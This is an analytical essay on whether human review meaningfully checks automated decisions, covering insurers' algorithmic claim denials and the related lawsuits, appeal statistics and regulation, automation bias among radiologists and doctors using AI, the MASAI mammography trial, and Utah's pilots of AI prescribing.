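Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built PxDx to speed up payment for certain routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes. It also said that the reviews took place after treatment, so they denied nobody care, and that its doctors did not reject claims without examining them. In a later court filing, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

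Some of Cigna's account is compatible with the reporting. A list that identifies mismatches also identifies matches, and ProPublica could not establish how many claims the system approved. The patients had already had their tests, too, though they then had to pay for them. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, was not convinced by the explanation that PxDx sped up payment, because Cigna had been paying these claims before PxDx existed.

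The 1.2-second reviews show that the doctors added nothing to most of these decisions, but not that the decisions were wrong. Muney maintained that the list picked out only claims Cigna had a right to deny. If he is right, a doctor with more time would have agreed with nearly all the denials, and the review was a fairly harmless formality. Nobody has published an error rate for PxDx denials, so his assertion remains untested.

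At least one denial was wrong. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had bone pain, and his own doctor suspected a lack of vitamin D. A $350 blood test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. He took the case to an independent reviewer, who decided seven months after the test that it had been justified. The second Cigna doctor had evidently looked at the records and still reached an absurd conclusion, so spending more time with the file does not guarantee a better decision.

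Cigna also timed its slower reviews. A later ProPublica article, republished by the campaign group PNHP, describes internal dashboards from early 2022 with time allowances of four minutes for a prior authorisation and four and a half for a decision about hospital discharge. Day, a Cigna medical director, recalled colleagues telling her they couldn't do the cases properly in four minutes.

### nH Predict: an estimate that sets the timetable

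The dispute about UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, concerns people leaving hospital who still need nursing or rehabilitation. Its subsidiary naviHealth uses a tool called nH Predict, which compares a patient with earlier patients. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the tool estimates how long the patient will stay in a nursing facility, how much function they will regain, how much therapy and help they will need, whether they might return to hospital, and where similar patients went afterwards.

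Wendell Potter (2026), a former Cigna executive who now campaigns against the industry, describes Gene Lokken's case in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group accepts that someone appealed on Lokken's behalf and that it did not cover his later care, but denies nearly everything else.

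His estate and other patients sued in November 2023. The *Amended Rule 26(f) Report* (2025) contains each side's summary of its case. The plaintiffs allege that nH Predict is the main factor in how much care a patient receives, that its estimate rests on superficial facts about the patient, and that UnitedHealth forces its nurses and doctors to follow it. The company answers that doctors, not AI, made the decisions.

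UnitedHealth says it uses two kinds of reviewer. About 2,000 care coordinators (nurses, therapists and similar professionals) may approve care but not deny it. If a coordinator can't tell whether a patient still qualifies, one of about 122 medical directors reviews the patient's clinical information and decides. The company says these doctors apply Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict, and that coordinators stopped using the tool for prior authorisation in May 2023.

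On paper, this is a much better design than PxDx. But the company also acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help choose when to review whether a patient should stay, though it says the coordinators make the final choice. The dates matter because every review is another chance to end the payments. If a patient who still needs care had a 5% chance of a wrong denial at each review, about 19% of such patients would wrongly lose their cover over four reviews, compared with 5% over one. So even if the doctors never saw the estimate, it would still affect how many patients they denied.

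Staff incentives could have a stronger effect. According to Potter, internal documents showed that in 2023 naviHealth set a target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. On a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. A coordinator under that pressure has the authority to approve more days but has good reason to refer the patient to a doctor instead.

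The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This is serious evidence about the arrangement as a whole, but it doesn't show how much of the increase was due to the software, because UnitedHealth brought in naviHealth's staff and procedures at the same time.

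### The promise of a doctor as a term of the contract

Neither insurer has faced a trial yet, and the surviving claims depend more on what the insurers had promised than on whether the denials were medically right.

In the Lokken case, Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims in February 2025 because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the two claims based on the contract proceed. UnitedHealth told members in its documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, and the court must decide whether they did.

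The patients' lawyers argue in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that members overpaid for their insurance because they did not get the review they had been promised. On this theory, even a member whose denial was medically correct could have overpaid. If the theory succeeds, a court will have to decide how much money the promised human review was worth.

In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether its developers meant it to replace doctors' judgement. The order does not cover the tool's data or source code. The company must also disclose how it evaluated and paid the relevant staff, and what its internal AI Review Board did. Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* adds that it must name the reviewers involved in denials for 300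 members of the proposed class. An outsider would need these records to tell a real review from a token one, and the patients spent more than two years in litigation before they got the order.

Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them represent all affected members, and expected the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Both dates may slip because she let UnitedHealth add a new defence on 1 September and told the parties to propose new deadlines (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026). The defence relies on the filed-rate doctrine, under which courts generally don't second-guess prices that a regulator has accepted.

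The Cigna case has followed a similar course. Patients sued in California in July 2023, alleging denials "en masse without meaningful medical review" (*Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)*, 2025). In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd let some of their claims proceed, which Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) attributes to Cigna's own requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care.

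Three of the six patients could not pursue their claims about PxDx. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that the judge accepted Cigna's argument, supported by a sworn statement from one of its doctors, that they lacked standing to claim the system had denied them anything. Patients can evidently sue over automated denials before anyone establishes whether the system handled their insurance claims.

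A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August removed one of the three named patients from the case, leaving two. A further *Joint Stipulation* (2026), filed later that month, records that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages and that lawyers would question its witnesses once for both this case and a parallel one in Connecticut. The parties were still gathering evidence.

### What happens to 1,000 denials

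Insurers point out that patients can appeal wrong denials. An appeal takes place after the denial, at the patient's request, and is in principle a proper second check. A Medicare Advantage plan must assign the appeal to someone who did not make the first decision, and if the plan still refuses, the case goes to an independent reviewer.

*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, has the latest national figures. Medicare Advantage insurers wholly or partly denied 4.1 million requests for prior authorisation in 2024, or 7.7% of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials. The insurers reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials, at least in part. The table converts these shares, and two others from the same analysis, into outcomes per 1,000 denials.

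| | Never appealed | Appealed and reversed | Appealed and upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Medicare Advantage plans, 2024 | 885 | 93 | 22 |
| Kaiser's Medicare Advantage plans, 2024 | 984 | 8 | 8 |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 936 | 18 | 46 |

People are more likely to appeal a denial when they have a strong case, so appealed denials are a poor sample of the rest. We therefore can't infer from the first row that about four in five of all denials are wrong. The lawsuit against UnitedHealth contains a similar inference. Potter explains that its widely quoted "90% error rate" is the share of challenged denials that were eventually reversed.

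If we assume that every appeal ends with the right answer, at least 93 of the 1,000 denials were wrong. At the other extreme, all 885 that nobody appealed could have been wrong too, making 978. An overturn rate of 81% is compatible with any error rate from about 9% to 98%. These are two of the possibilities:

| Per 1,000 denials | If patients mostly appeal wrong denials | If patients appeal right and wrong denials about equally |
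|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials | 130 | 800 |
| Wrong denials reversed on appeal | 93 (72%) | 93 (12%) |
| Wrong denials that stand | 37 | 707 |
| Correct denials upheld on appeal | 22 | 22 |
| Overturn rate | 81% | 81% |

Appeals overturn most of the wrong denials in the first case and about one in eight in the second. Across 4.1 million denials, roughly 150,000 wrong ones would stand in the first case and 2.9 million in the second. A regulator can't tell from the overturn rate which case is closer to the truth.

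A random sample of denials can show how often they are mistaken. In a report published in 2022, the inspector general of the US health department had doctors and coding experts re-examine 250 prior authorisation denials, drawn at random from one week in June 2019 at 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers. They found that 13% of the denied requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. That figure is much closer to those in the first column than to those in the second, and it is the best evidence that most denials are not mistakes. However, the sample predates UnitedHealth's use of nH Predict, which began in July 2019.

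The 13% and the 2024 appeals also can't be combined to show that only 37 wrong denials in every 1,000 survive, because a reversal may not correct a mistake. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked the right paperwork. In that case, the denial can be correct on the file as it stood, and the plan can still rightly reverse it when the missing records arrive. If some of the 93 reversals were of this kind, appeals caught fewer of the original mistakes than the table suggests.

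A low overturn rate also does not show that an insurer decides well. Kaiser reversed 51% of appealed denials, the lowest share among the insurers, but its members appealed only 1.6% of all its denials. Kaiser may make fewer mistakes, it may uphold more of its mistakes on appeal, or its members may accept its decisions because it generally runs its own hospitals.

Patients might not appeal because the bill is small, because they are too ill, or because they assume that a doctor really did judge their case. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. If it denied 1,000 claims of $350 each, and 50 patients appealed and won, it would pay out $17,500 and keep $332,500. Howrigon, the former executive, could see the financial sense in denying every claim and waiting to see who appealed.

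Patients in nursing facilities have less time to appeal than Cigna's patients did. They normally get two days' notice that their cover is ending, and they have to request a fast review by an independent organisation by noon on the day before it ends. UnitedHealth says in its court filing that patients receive a detailed explanation of the decision only after they appeal. A 91-year-old with a broken leg therefore has to decide whether to appeal before seeing that explanation, and he risks a large bill if he stays in the facility and loses. KFF's figures do not include these fast appeals.

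Potter reports an allegation that only about 0.2% of patients appealed nH Predict denials. That figure is suspiciously close to one PBS cited from federal data, which showed that customers appealed about 0.2% of more than 49 million denials in 2021. Those data cover plans sold through the government's insurance marketplace, not Medicare Advantage. The true share for nursing-home patients may be considerably higher.

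### Rules that require individual judgement

Since January 2024, a federal rule has forbidden Medicare Advantage plans from being more restrictive than traditional Medicare. They must base decisions about medical necessity on the individual, taking into account the patient's medical history, the treating doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. In February 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, said in guidance that plans may use an algorithm to assist them, but can't end a patient's cover solely because of a predicted length of stay. The Lokken plaintiffs allege a practice close to the one this guidance rules out.

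California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies to any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" that an insurer uses to review medical necessity, so an insurer would gain little by arguing that its system is not an algorithm. The tool must consider the patient's own history and circumstances and may not rely solely on group data. Only a licensed doctor, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may deny care as medically unnecessary. Insurers must periodically review the tool's performance and let the state inspect it.

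A system like PxDx would probably break this law even if a doctor signed each denial, because the software compares two codes and ignores the patient's history. But the state would have to inspect the system to detect the violation, since the denial letter would look the same as any other.

Other states chose different wording:

- Texas forbids insurers' reviewers to use an automated system to make a denial "wholly or partly", and lets the state audit their use of such systems at any time.
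- Arizona has required medical directors since July 2026 to review each denial individually and use independent judgement, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation.
- Nebraska does not allow AI to be the sole basis for a denial and requires insurers to disclose their use of it.
- Maryland has rules much like California's, and also makes insurers report whether they used AI in their denials.

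The Nebraska wording has the same weakness as the word "solely" in European data protection law, because an insurer can satisfy it by adding a doctor who changes nothing. The Texas wording avoids this, but if a doctor denies a request after reading a summary written by software, it is hard to say whether the software partly made the decision.

State laws also leave out many patients. Federal law largely prevents states from regulating Medicare Advantage plans or the health plans that large employers fund themselves, which cover most Americans insured through work. Gene Lokken had a Medicare Advantage plan, so SB 1120 would not have helped him even if he had lived in California.

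### WISeR: the same method in traditional Medicare

Traditional Medicare, in which the government pays doctors and hospitals directly, has required little prior authorisation, with about 2 reviews per 100 patients in 2024 compared with 170 in Medicare Advantage. On 1 January 2026 CMS began testing wider use of prior authorisation, with AI, in New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, Arizona and Washington. The test, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, covers services that CMS considers vulnerable to fraud or abuse, including skin substitutes for chronic wounds, nerve-stimulating implants and some procedures for pain.

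Technology companies run the reviews, one company in each state. Their software may approve a request, but only a licensed clinician may reject it. Providers can resubmit a rejected request any number of times. They can also treat a patient without submitting a request, but they then face a review before Medicare pays.

The companies receive a share of the money Medicare saves when their reviews prevent unnecessary care. CMS adjusts the payment for the quality of their work, but a company still earns more when its clinicians deny more requests and the denials stand. Like naviHealth's coordinators, the clinicians have the authority to disagree with the software but work for a company that may lose money when they do.

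The pilot's first year has not ended, so there is no full-year record of its denials, appeals or effects on patients. When CMS publishes a denial rate, it will be hard to compare with Medicare Advantage's. Traditional Medicare already denied 22.9% of requests in 2024, three times the Medicare Advantage rate, largely because it asks for authorisation only where it suspects a problem.

Because CMS pays the bills for everyone in traditional Medicare, it can follow patients whose requests the companies rejected and see whether they later needed emergency care or more expensive treatment. It can also compare the six states with the others. No state regulator can make these checks on a private insurer using only a doctor's signature and a policy document.

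### Signatures, minutes and outcomes

Under most of these rules, a regulator can easily check that a doctor signed. Doctors signed the PxDx denials, and a former official who helped to conceive the process said Cigna's lawyers had approved it. To check whether the doctor considered the individual patient, a regulator has to look at what happened before the signature.

The time doctors spend on each case is an obvious place to start, and insurers already record it. Cigna's scorecards counted each doctor's PxDx cases every month, and its dashboards timed the slower reviews. None of the rules described here sets a minimum time or requires insurers to report the average. A minimum would be easy to evade, because a doctor can leave a file open without reading it. But even without a precise threshold, a regulator who saw that one doctor had denied 121,000 claims in two months would know that something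 was wrong.

Since 2026, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to publish the shares of authorisation requests they approve, deny, and approve after appeal. These shares are hard to compare because an insurer can lower its published denial rate by requiring authorisation for things it always approves. In 2024, UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of requests and its competitor Elevance denied 4.2%. But UnitedHealth required only about 1.0 request per member, compared with 3.0 at Elevance, so both companies issued about 130 denials per 1,000 members. Centene, with 2.9 requests per member and a denial rate of 12.3%, issued about 360.

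Members of Congress have proposed penalising insurers whose denials are reversed too often on appeal. An insurer could avoid the penalty by making better initial decisions or by rejecting more appeals. Rejecting more appeals costs the insurer less, but it would deny coverage to patients whose appeals were justified.

The inspector general's method is harder for an insurer to manipulate, because the insurer does not control which cases the reviewers see. Independent doctors could estimate an insurer's error rate to within about five percentage points by re-examining 400 of its denials, chosen at random. The sample would mostly be denials that nobody had appealed, and the doctors could record how long the original reviewer had spent on each.

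## Radiologists checking AI in breast screening

Breast screening programs track their mistakes better than health insurers do. If a radiologist clears the mammogram (a breast X-ray) of a woman who has cancer, the woman will often find out within a year or two, and researchers can match her diagnosis to the earlier image. Doctors call a cancer found between a clear result and the next screening an interval cancer. Screening also relied on human review before it used AI, because European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram.

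### Double reading, and where AI can fit in

Each of the two radiologists judges whether the woman should come back for further tests. In Germany they work independently and sometimes need a consensus meeting or an arbiter, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. In the Skåne region of southern Sweden, the second radiologist can see the first one's decision.

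*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. The second radiologist therefore reads about 2,300 mammograms for each extra cancer found, and many countries are short of radiologists. Two readers still miss some cancers. In 20–30% of interval cancers, the previous mammogram shows highly suspicious signs on review.

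A British trial called EDITH is testing whether AI can replace the second reader of mammograms, with 700,000 women at 30 sites, according to *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026). In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the trial but warned that it would not relieve the immediate shortage of radiologists.

AI can also sort mammograms by risk, so that radiologists spend less time on those with the lowest risk, mark suspicious areas on screen to prompt the reader, or act as a third reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* summarises the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which radiologists did not see the AI's result while reading, but a woman's images went to the consensus meeting if the AI gave them a high score, even if both radiologists had cleared her.

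### When the prompt is wrong

Prompts carry the greatest risk of automation bias, because the radiologist sees the software's assessment while forming her own. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the researchers had chosen but the radiologists believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

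| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better when the AI's suggestion was wrong, but even the very experienced ones got fewer than half of those mammograms right. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow the AI when it rated a mammogram as more suspicious than it was.

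Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that systems in clinical use make far fewer errors than the one in this experiment, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. The experiment therefore shows that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists, but not how many mistakes they cause in practice. By the figures in the table, a very experienced radiologist would rate about 71% of mammograms correctly with a system that was wrong 30% of the time, and about 81% with one that was wrong 3% of the time. The second figure could be too high, since people who rarely see a system fail may check it less carefully.

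Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, used real software and its real mistakes. Ten readers from England's screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms alone and again six weeks later with the software's prompts. The set included 14 cancers that the software had missed. The median reader caught 71% of these alone but only 39% with the software. The readers' eyes also paused on the images slightly less often when they used the software.

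The software's false alarms did no such harm. Readers correctly cleared 39% of those mammograms with the prompts, up from 21% without them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one healthy woman's mammogram on which the software placed three marks with suspicion scores between 10% and 35%. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something for recall without the software, but only two did so with it. The low scores may have reassured them.

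According to *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), a second reader improves safety only if it does not fail on the same cases, for the same reasons, as the first. Prompts from the software can lead readers to repeat its mistakes. Suppose the software misses 10 of 100 cancers. Readers like those in the British study would miss about 3 of those 10 working alone, and about 6 with the prompts. Prompts would still do more good than harm if they helped readers find at least four more of the other 90 cancers. They may well do so. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, and were better on average at distinguishing those with cancer from those without when they had AI support. Taib and colleagues deliberately filled their test with the software's errors, so it can't show whether prompts do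 more good than harm overall.

It is unclear how well experience protects reviewers from being misled by AI. In a small study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false alarms from AI strongly swayed inexperienced readers but did not change how often very experienced readers rated a scan as normal. In the two mammography studies, however, wrong AI advice swayed experienced radiologists too. Radiologists in a Milan study followed deliberately wrong advice in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*.

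### A trial with 106,000 women

The Swedish MASAI trial tested AI in a working screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score. If it was 8 or higher, they first read the mammogram without prompts and then saw marks around suspicious areas. They were told to recall women in the riskiest 1% unless the alarm was obviously false.

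The figures below come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), except those for interval cancers, which come from the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026).

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
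| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Mammogram readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists with AI found 29% more cancers per woman screened, with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have started to introduce the method. AI-supported programmes in Denmark and Germany have also found more cancers, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, though the comparisons were not randomised.

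The trial aimed to show that the AI group would have at most 20% more interval cancers, those found between screenings, than the other group, and it did. The AI group had 12% fewer, which ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents as a reduction. But the margin of error runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, and a European expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, calls the difference nonsignificant. The trial shows that radiologists could safely do much less reading, but it is only weak evidence that women will have fewer interval cancers.

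Screening with AI found 76 more cancers than screening without it, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards in the AI group. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, so unless the gap is due to chance, most of the extra ones would probably have surfaced after the follow-up ended, or never. Early detection can save a woman's life, but it leads to needless treatment if the cancer would never have harmed her. Encouragingly, most of the extra cancers were invasive, and there was no increase in the lowest-grade in situ cancers (those that have not spread into surrounding tissue). The trial did not measure deaths, but later screening rounds should make it clearer how many of the extra cancers would eventually have surfaced.

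### What the radiologists contributed

MASAI's AI group differed from the other group in its use of risk scores and prompts, the number of readers, and the instruction about the riskiest 1%, and the trial can't separate the effects of these differences. Gommers correctly told ecancer that the study does not support replacing health professionals with AI. The trial could not have supported this, because a radiologist read every mammogram and there was no group in which the software decided alone.

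Lång and colleagues designed the arrangement to use the bias AI introduces. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when they knew the risk was low, and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was high. The EU's AI Act treats the same influence as a hazard that reviewers should stay aware of.

The trial's interim analysis, of about 40,000 women in the AI group, shows where the radiologists found cancers.

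| AI risk score | Women | Radiologists reading | Cancers found | Women per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | 5,077 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |

The radiologists clearly didn't just follow the software's warnings. They recalled 416 of the 2,875 women with the highest score, and half of the women they recalled had cancer. Recalling everyone with that score would have worried another 2,459 women, most of them needlessly. Lång and colleagues took the unchanged rate of false alarms as a sign that the AI had introduced no harmful automation bias. That rate is good evidence that readers resist false alarms, but it doesn't show whether they catch the cancers the software misses, something the British readers did badly.

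Radiologists found only six cancers among the 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7. At 50 mammograms an hour, the speed that Lång and colleagues assume, they spent about 100 hours reading for each cancer they found. Six may have been nearly all the cancers visible on those mammograms, or only a small share. To find out, researchers would need to count the interval cancers among women with low scores and ask radiologists who hadn't seen the scores to read the earlier images. In earlier studies, the same software gave its highest score to only 45% of interval cancers, so it ranks many cancers too low.

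Even if readers had missed those six cancers, which the software had rated as low risk, screening would still have found 238 cancers in the AI group by that point, compared with 203 under double reading by two radiologists.

### Doctors with faulty advice from language models

A radiologist can check an area the AI has marked on a mammogram by looking at it. But when a language model gives a doctor a diagnosis in fluent prose, checking it may take as much thought as working out the diagnosis unaided. Sánchez suggests that this difference is one reason AI has helped doctors more with images than with open-ended diagnosis, though nobody has tested the idea directly.

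Doctors seem vulnerable to bad advice of this kind even after training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor worked through six written cases. Half had access to ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations, and the other half had versions with serious errors planted in three of the cases. Consulting the recommendations was optional, but about 70% of the doctors did, according to NEJM Clinician.

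Doctors given error-free advice scored an average of 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given faulty advice scored 73.3%. The difference was 14 percentage points after adjustment. The faulty advice contained errors in only half of the cases, so the loss on those cases was presumably about twice as large. All the doctors had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped, only that it didn't fully protect them from faulty advice.

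A newer trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy. In it, 72 trained doctors received advice from a later version of ChatGPT, again with errors in three of six cases. Some also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than doctors who saw only the advice (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). They reviewed the advice better because other software flagged doubtful cases. A hospital with such a warning system could also use it to hold back doubtful advice before doctors see it.

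Citations can make wrong advice more persuasive. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology doctors to answer questions alone, then showed them an AI's answer with its citations and let them answer again. When the doctor had been right and the AI was wrong, doctors kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did.

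The AI raised the doctors' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%, but the doctors did badly as a check on the AI. The study's counts imply that the AI alone was right for 644 of the 736 answers, or 87.5%. The doctors ended up right in 31 of the 92 cases where the AI was wrong, but wrong in 67 of the 644 where it was right, which left 608 correct answers. To improve on an AI this accurate, reviewers need to be more than seven times as likely to depart from a wrong answer as from a correct one. These doctors were only about three times as likely.

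Doctors may also gain little from a model that outperforms them. In a trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, 50 doctors scored a median of 76% on difficult cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *AI Consilium* (2026) mentions a later trial in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with ordinary resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. Doctors using AI in that trial did not clearly do better than the AI alone.

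### Whether reviewers keep their skill

A reviewer who can find errors when a hospital installs AI software may gradually lose that ability. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look inside the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In one randomised trial of 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients when they used software that points out possible adenomas, compared with 40.4% without it.

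In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of how doctors used to such software performed without it. According to Sánchez, they looked at 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had begun using AI routinely. In the three months before routine use began, these doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies, or 28.4%. In the three months after, they found them in 145 of the 648 they performed without AI, or 22.4%.

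That is a worrying fall, but AI may not have caused it. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors or patients, and the patients who had a colonoscopy without AI in the second period may have differed from those in the first. The season or some other change at the centres may also have contributed. Three months is too short to show whether a loss of skill would last, and radiologists would not necessarily lose skill in the same way.

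MASAI may have protected its radiologists from this problem. Before each session, a radiologist rolled a die to decide whether to read mammograms from the AI group or the control group, so all of them kept practising without AI. A clinic that uses AI for every mammogram gives its radiologists no such practice. If Budzyń and colleagues are right about the cause, radiologists could be worse at catching the software's mistakes after a few years of routine use than they were in the trial.

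### When the software outperforms the reviewer

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on people working with AI, combining 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People working with AI generally did better than people alone. But they averaged 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, which is the shortfall that Wilson and colleagues cite. MIT Sloan notes that combinations were more likely to succeed when the task was to create content.

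An October 2026 update, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), covers 1,955 results, many of them with newer, generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and again did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few experiments also tested the AI alone. Most of this research can therefore show whether AI helps people, but the value of human review depends on whether people improve on the AI alone. The results also vary enormously, so the average is a poor guide to any particular clinic.

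In breast screening, software may be close to outperforming the individual radiologist. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, reports that AI has been better than radiologists at telling cancers from healthy breasts in laboratory tests. On images from ordinary screening, it performed about as well as the radiologists who first read them. If the software keeps improving, radiologists could add more errors than they remove, as the better team of loan reviewers did in the earlier example, especially if the remaining errors are also harder for people to see.

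One response is to have radiologists read only the scans that the AI rates as high-risk. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study which estimated that this would cut human reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how radiologists would use the time saved. The hours spent finding one more cancer among low-risk women might prevent more deaths if they were used to shorten the wait for a biopsy.

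Another response is to keep radiologists' judgement independent, by having them read the mammograms before they see the AI's result or by showing them the result only at the consensus meeting. This helps them catch cancers that the software misses. However, it loses the time that sorting saves, and somebody still has to decide which reading to accept when the two disagree.

Neither response protects patients if the software is much worse than its users think. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of the cases, and 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors who saw one alert at a time could not tell how often it was wrong. The MASAI researchers plan to keep the trial's mammograms to test each new version of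 the software on women whose outcomes they already know.

Radiologists will probably remain useful longest when a woman comes back for further tests after a mammogram. They can then learn things that the image does not show, such as whether she has felt a lump or what a biopsy found, so they have a much better chance of correcting the software than a colleague who only looks at the same image again.

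## Utah's pilots: reducing doctors' review of AI prescriptions in stages

If doctors may eventually add more errors than they remove when checking a good AI system, someone has to decide when they should stop. Utah is testing a way to base that decision on evidence. At first, doctors must approve every prescription a company's AI recommends. If the AI does well, the state lets the company reduce this review in stages.

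### New acne prescriptions and older renewals

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health, a digital health start-up, began a one-year pilot in which its AI issues new prescriptions for acne. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, patients pay a $4.99 subscription, describe their health and upload photos of their face. The AI analyses the photos and recommends a treatment, and patients check in weekly.

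*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which runs the pilots, gives stricter terms in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Two doctors must approve each early prescription. To advance, the AI must agree with the doctors at least 95% of the time and miss no "hard stops", conditions such as pregnancy, severe acne or being under 18 that forbid it to prescribe. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, so most mistakes should do little lasting harm.

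Utah's first prescribing pilot, with the company Doctronic, began in January 2026 and covers only renewals. Its list of about 190 drugs, which includes blood thinners and antidepressants, is much riskier than Nolla's. The patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or bottle. The AI then checks a prescription database and asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* describes the terms on which a third company, Legion Health, renews psychiatric prescriptions.

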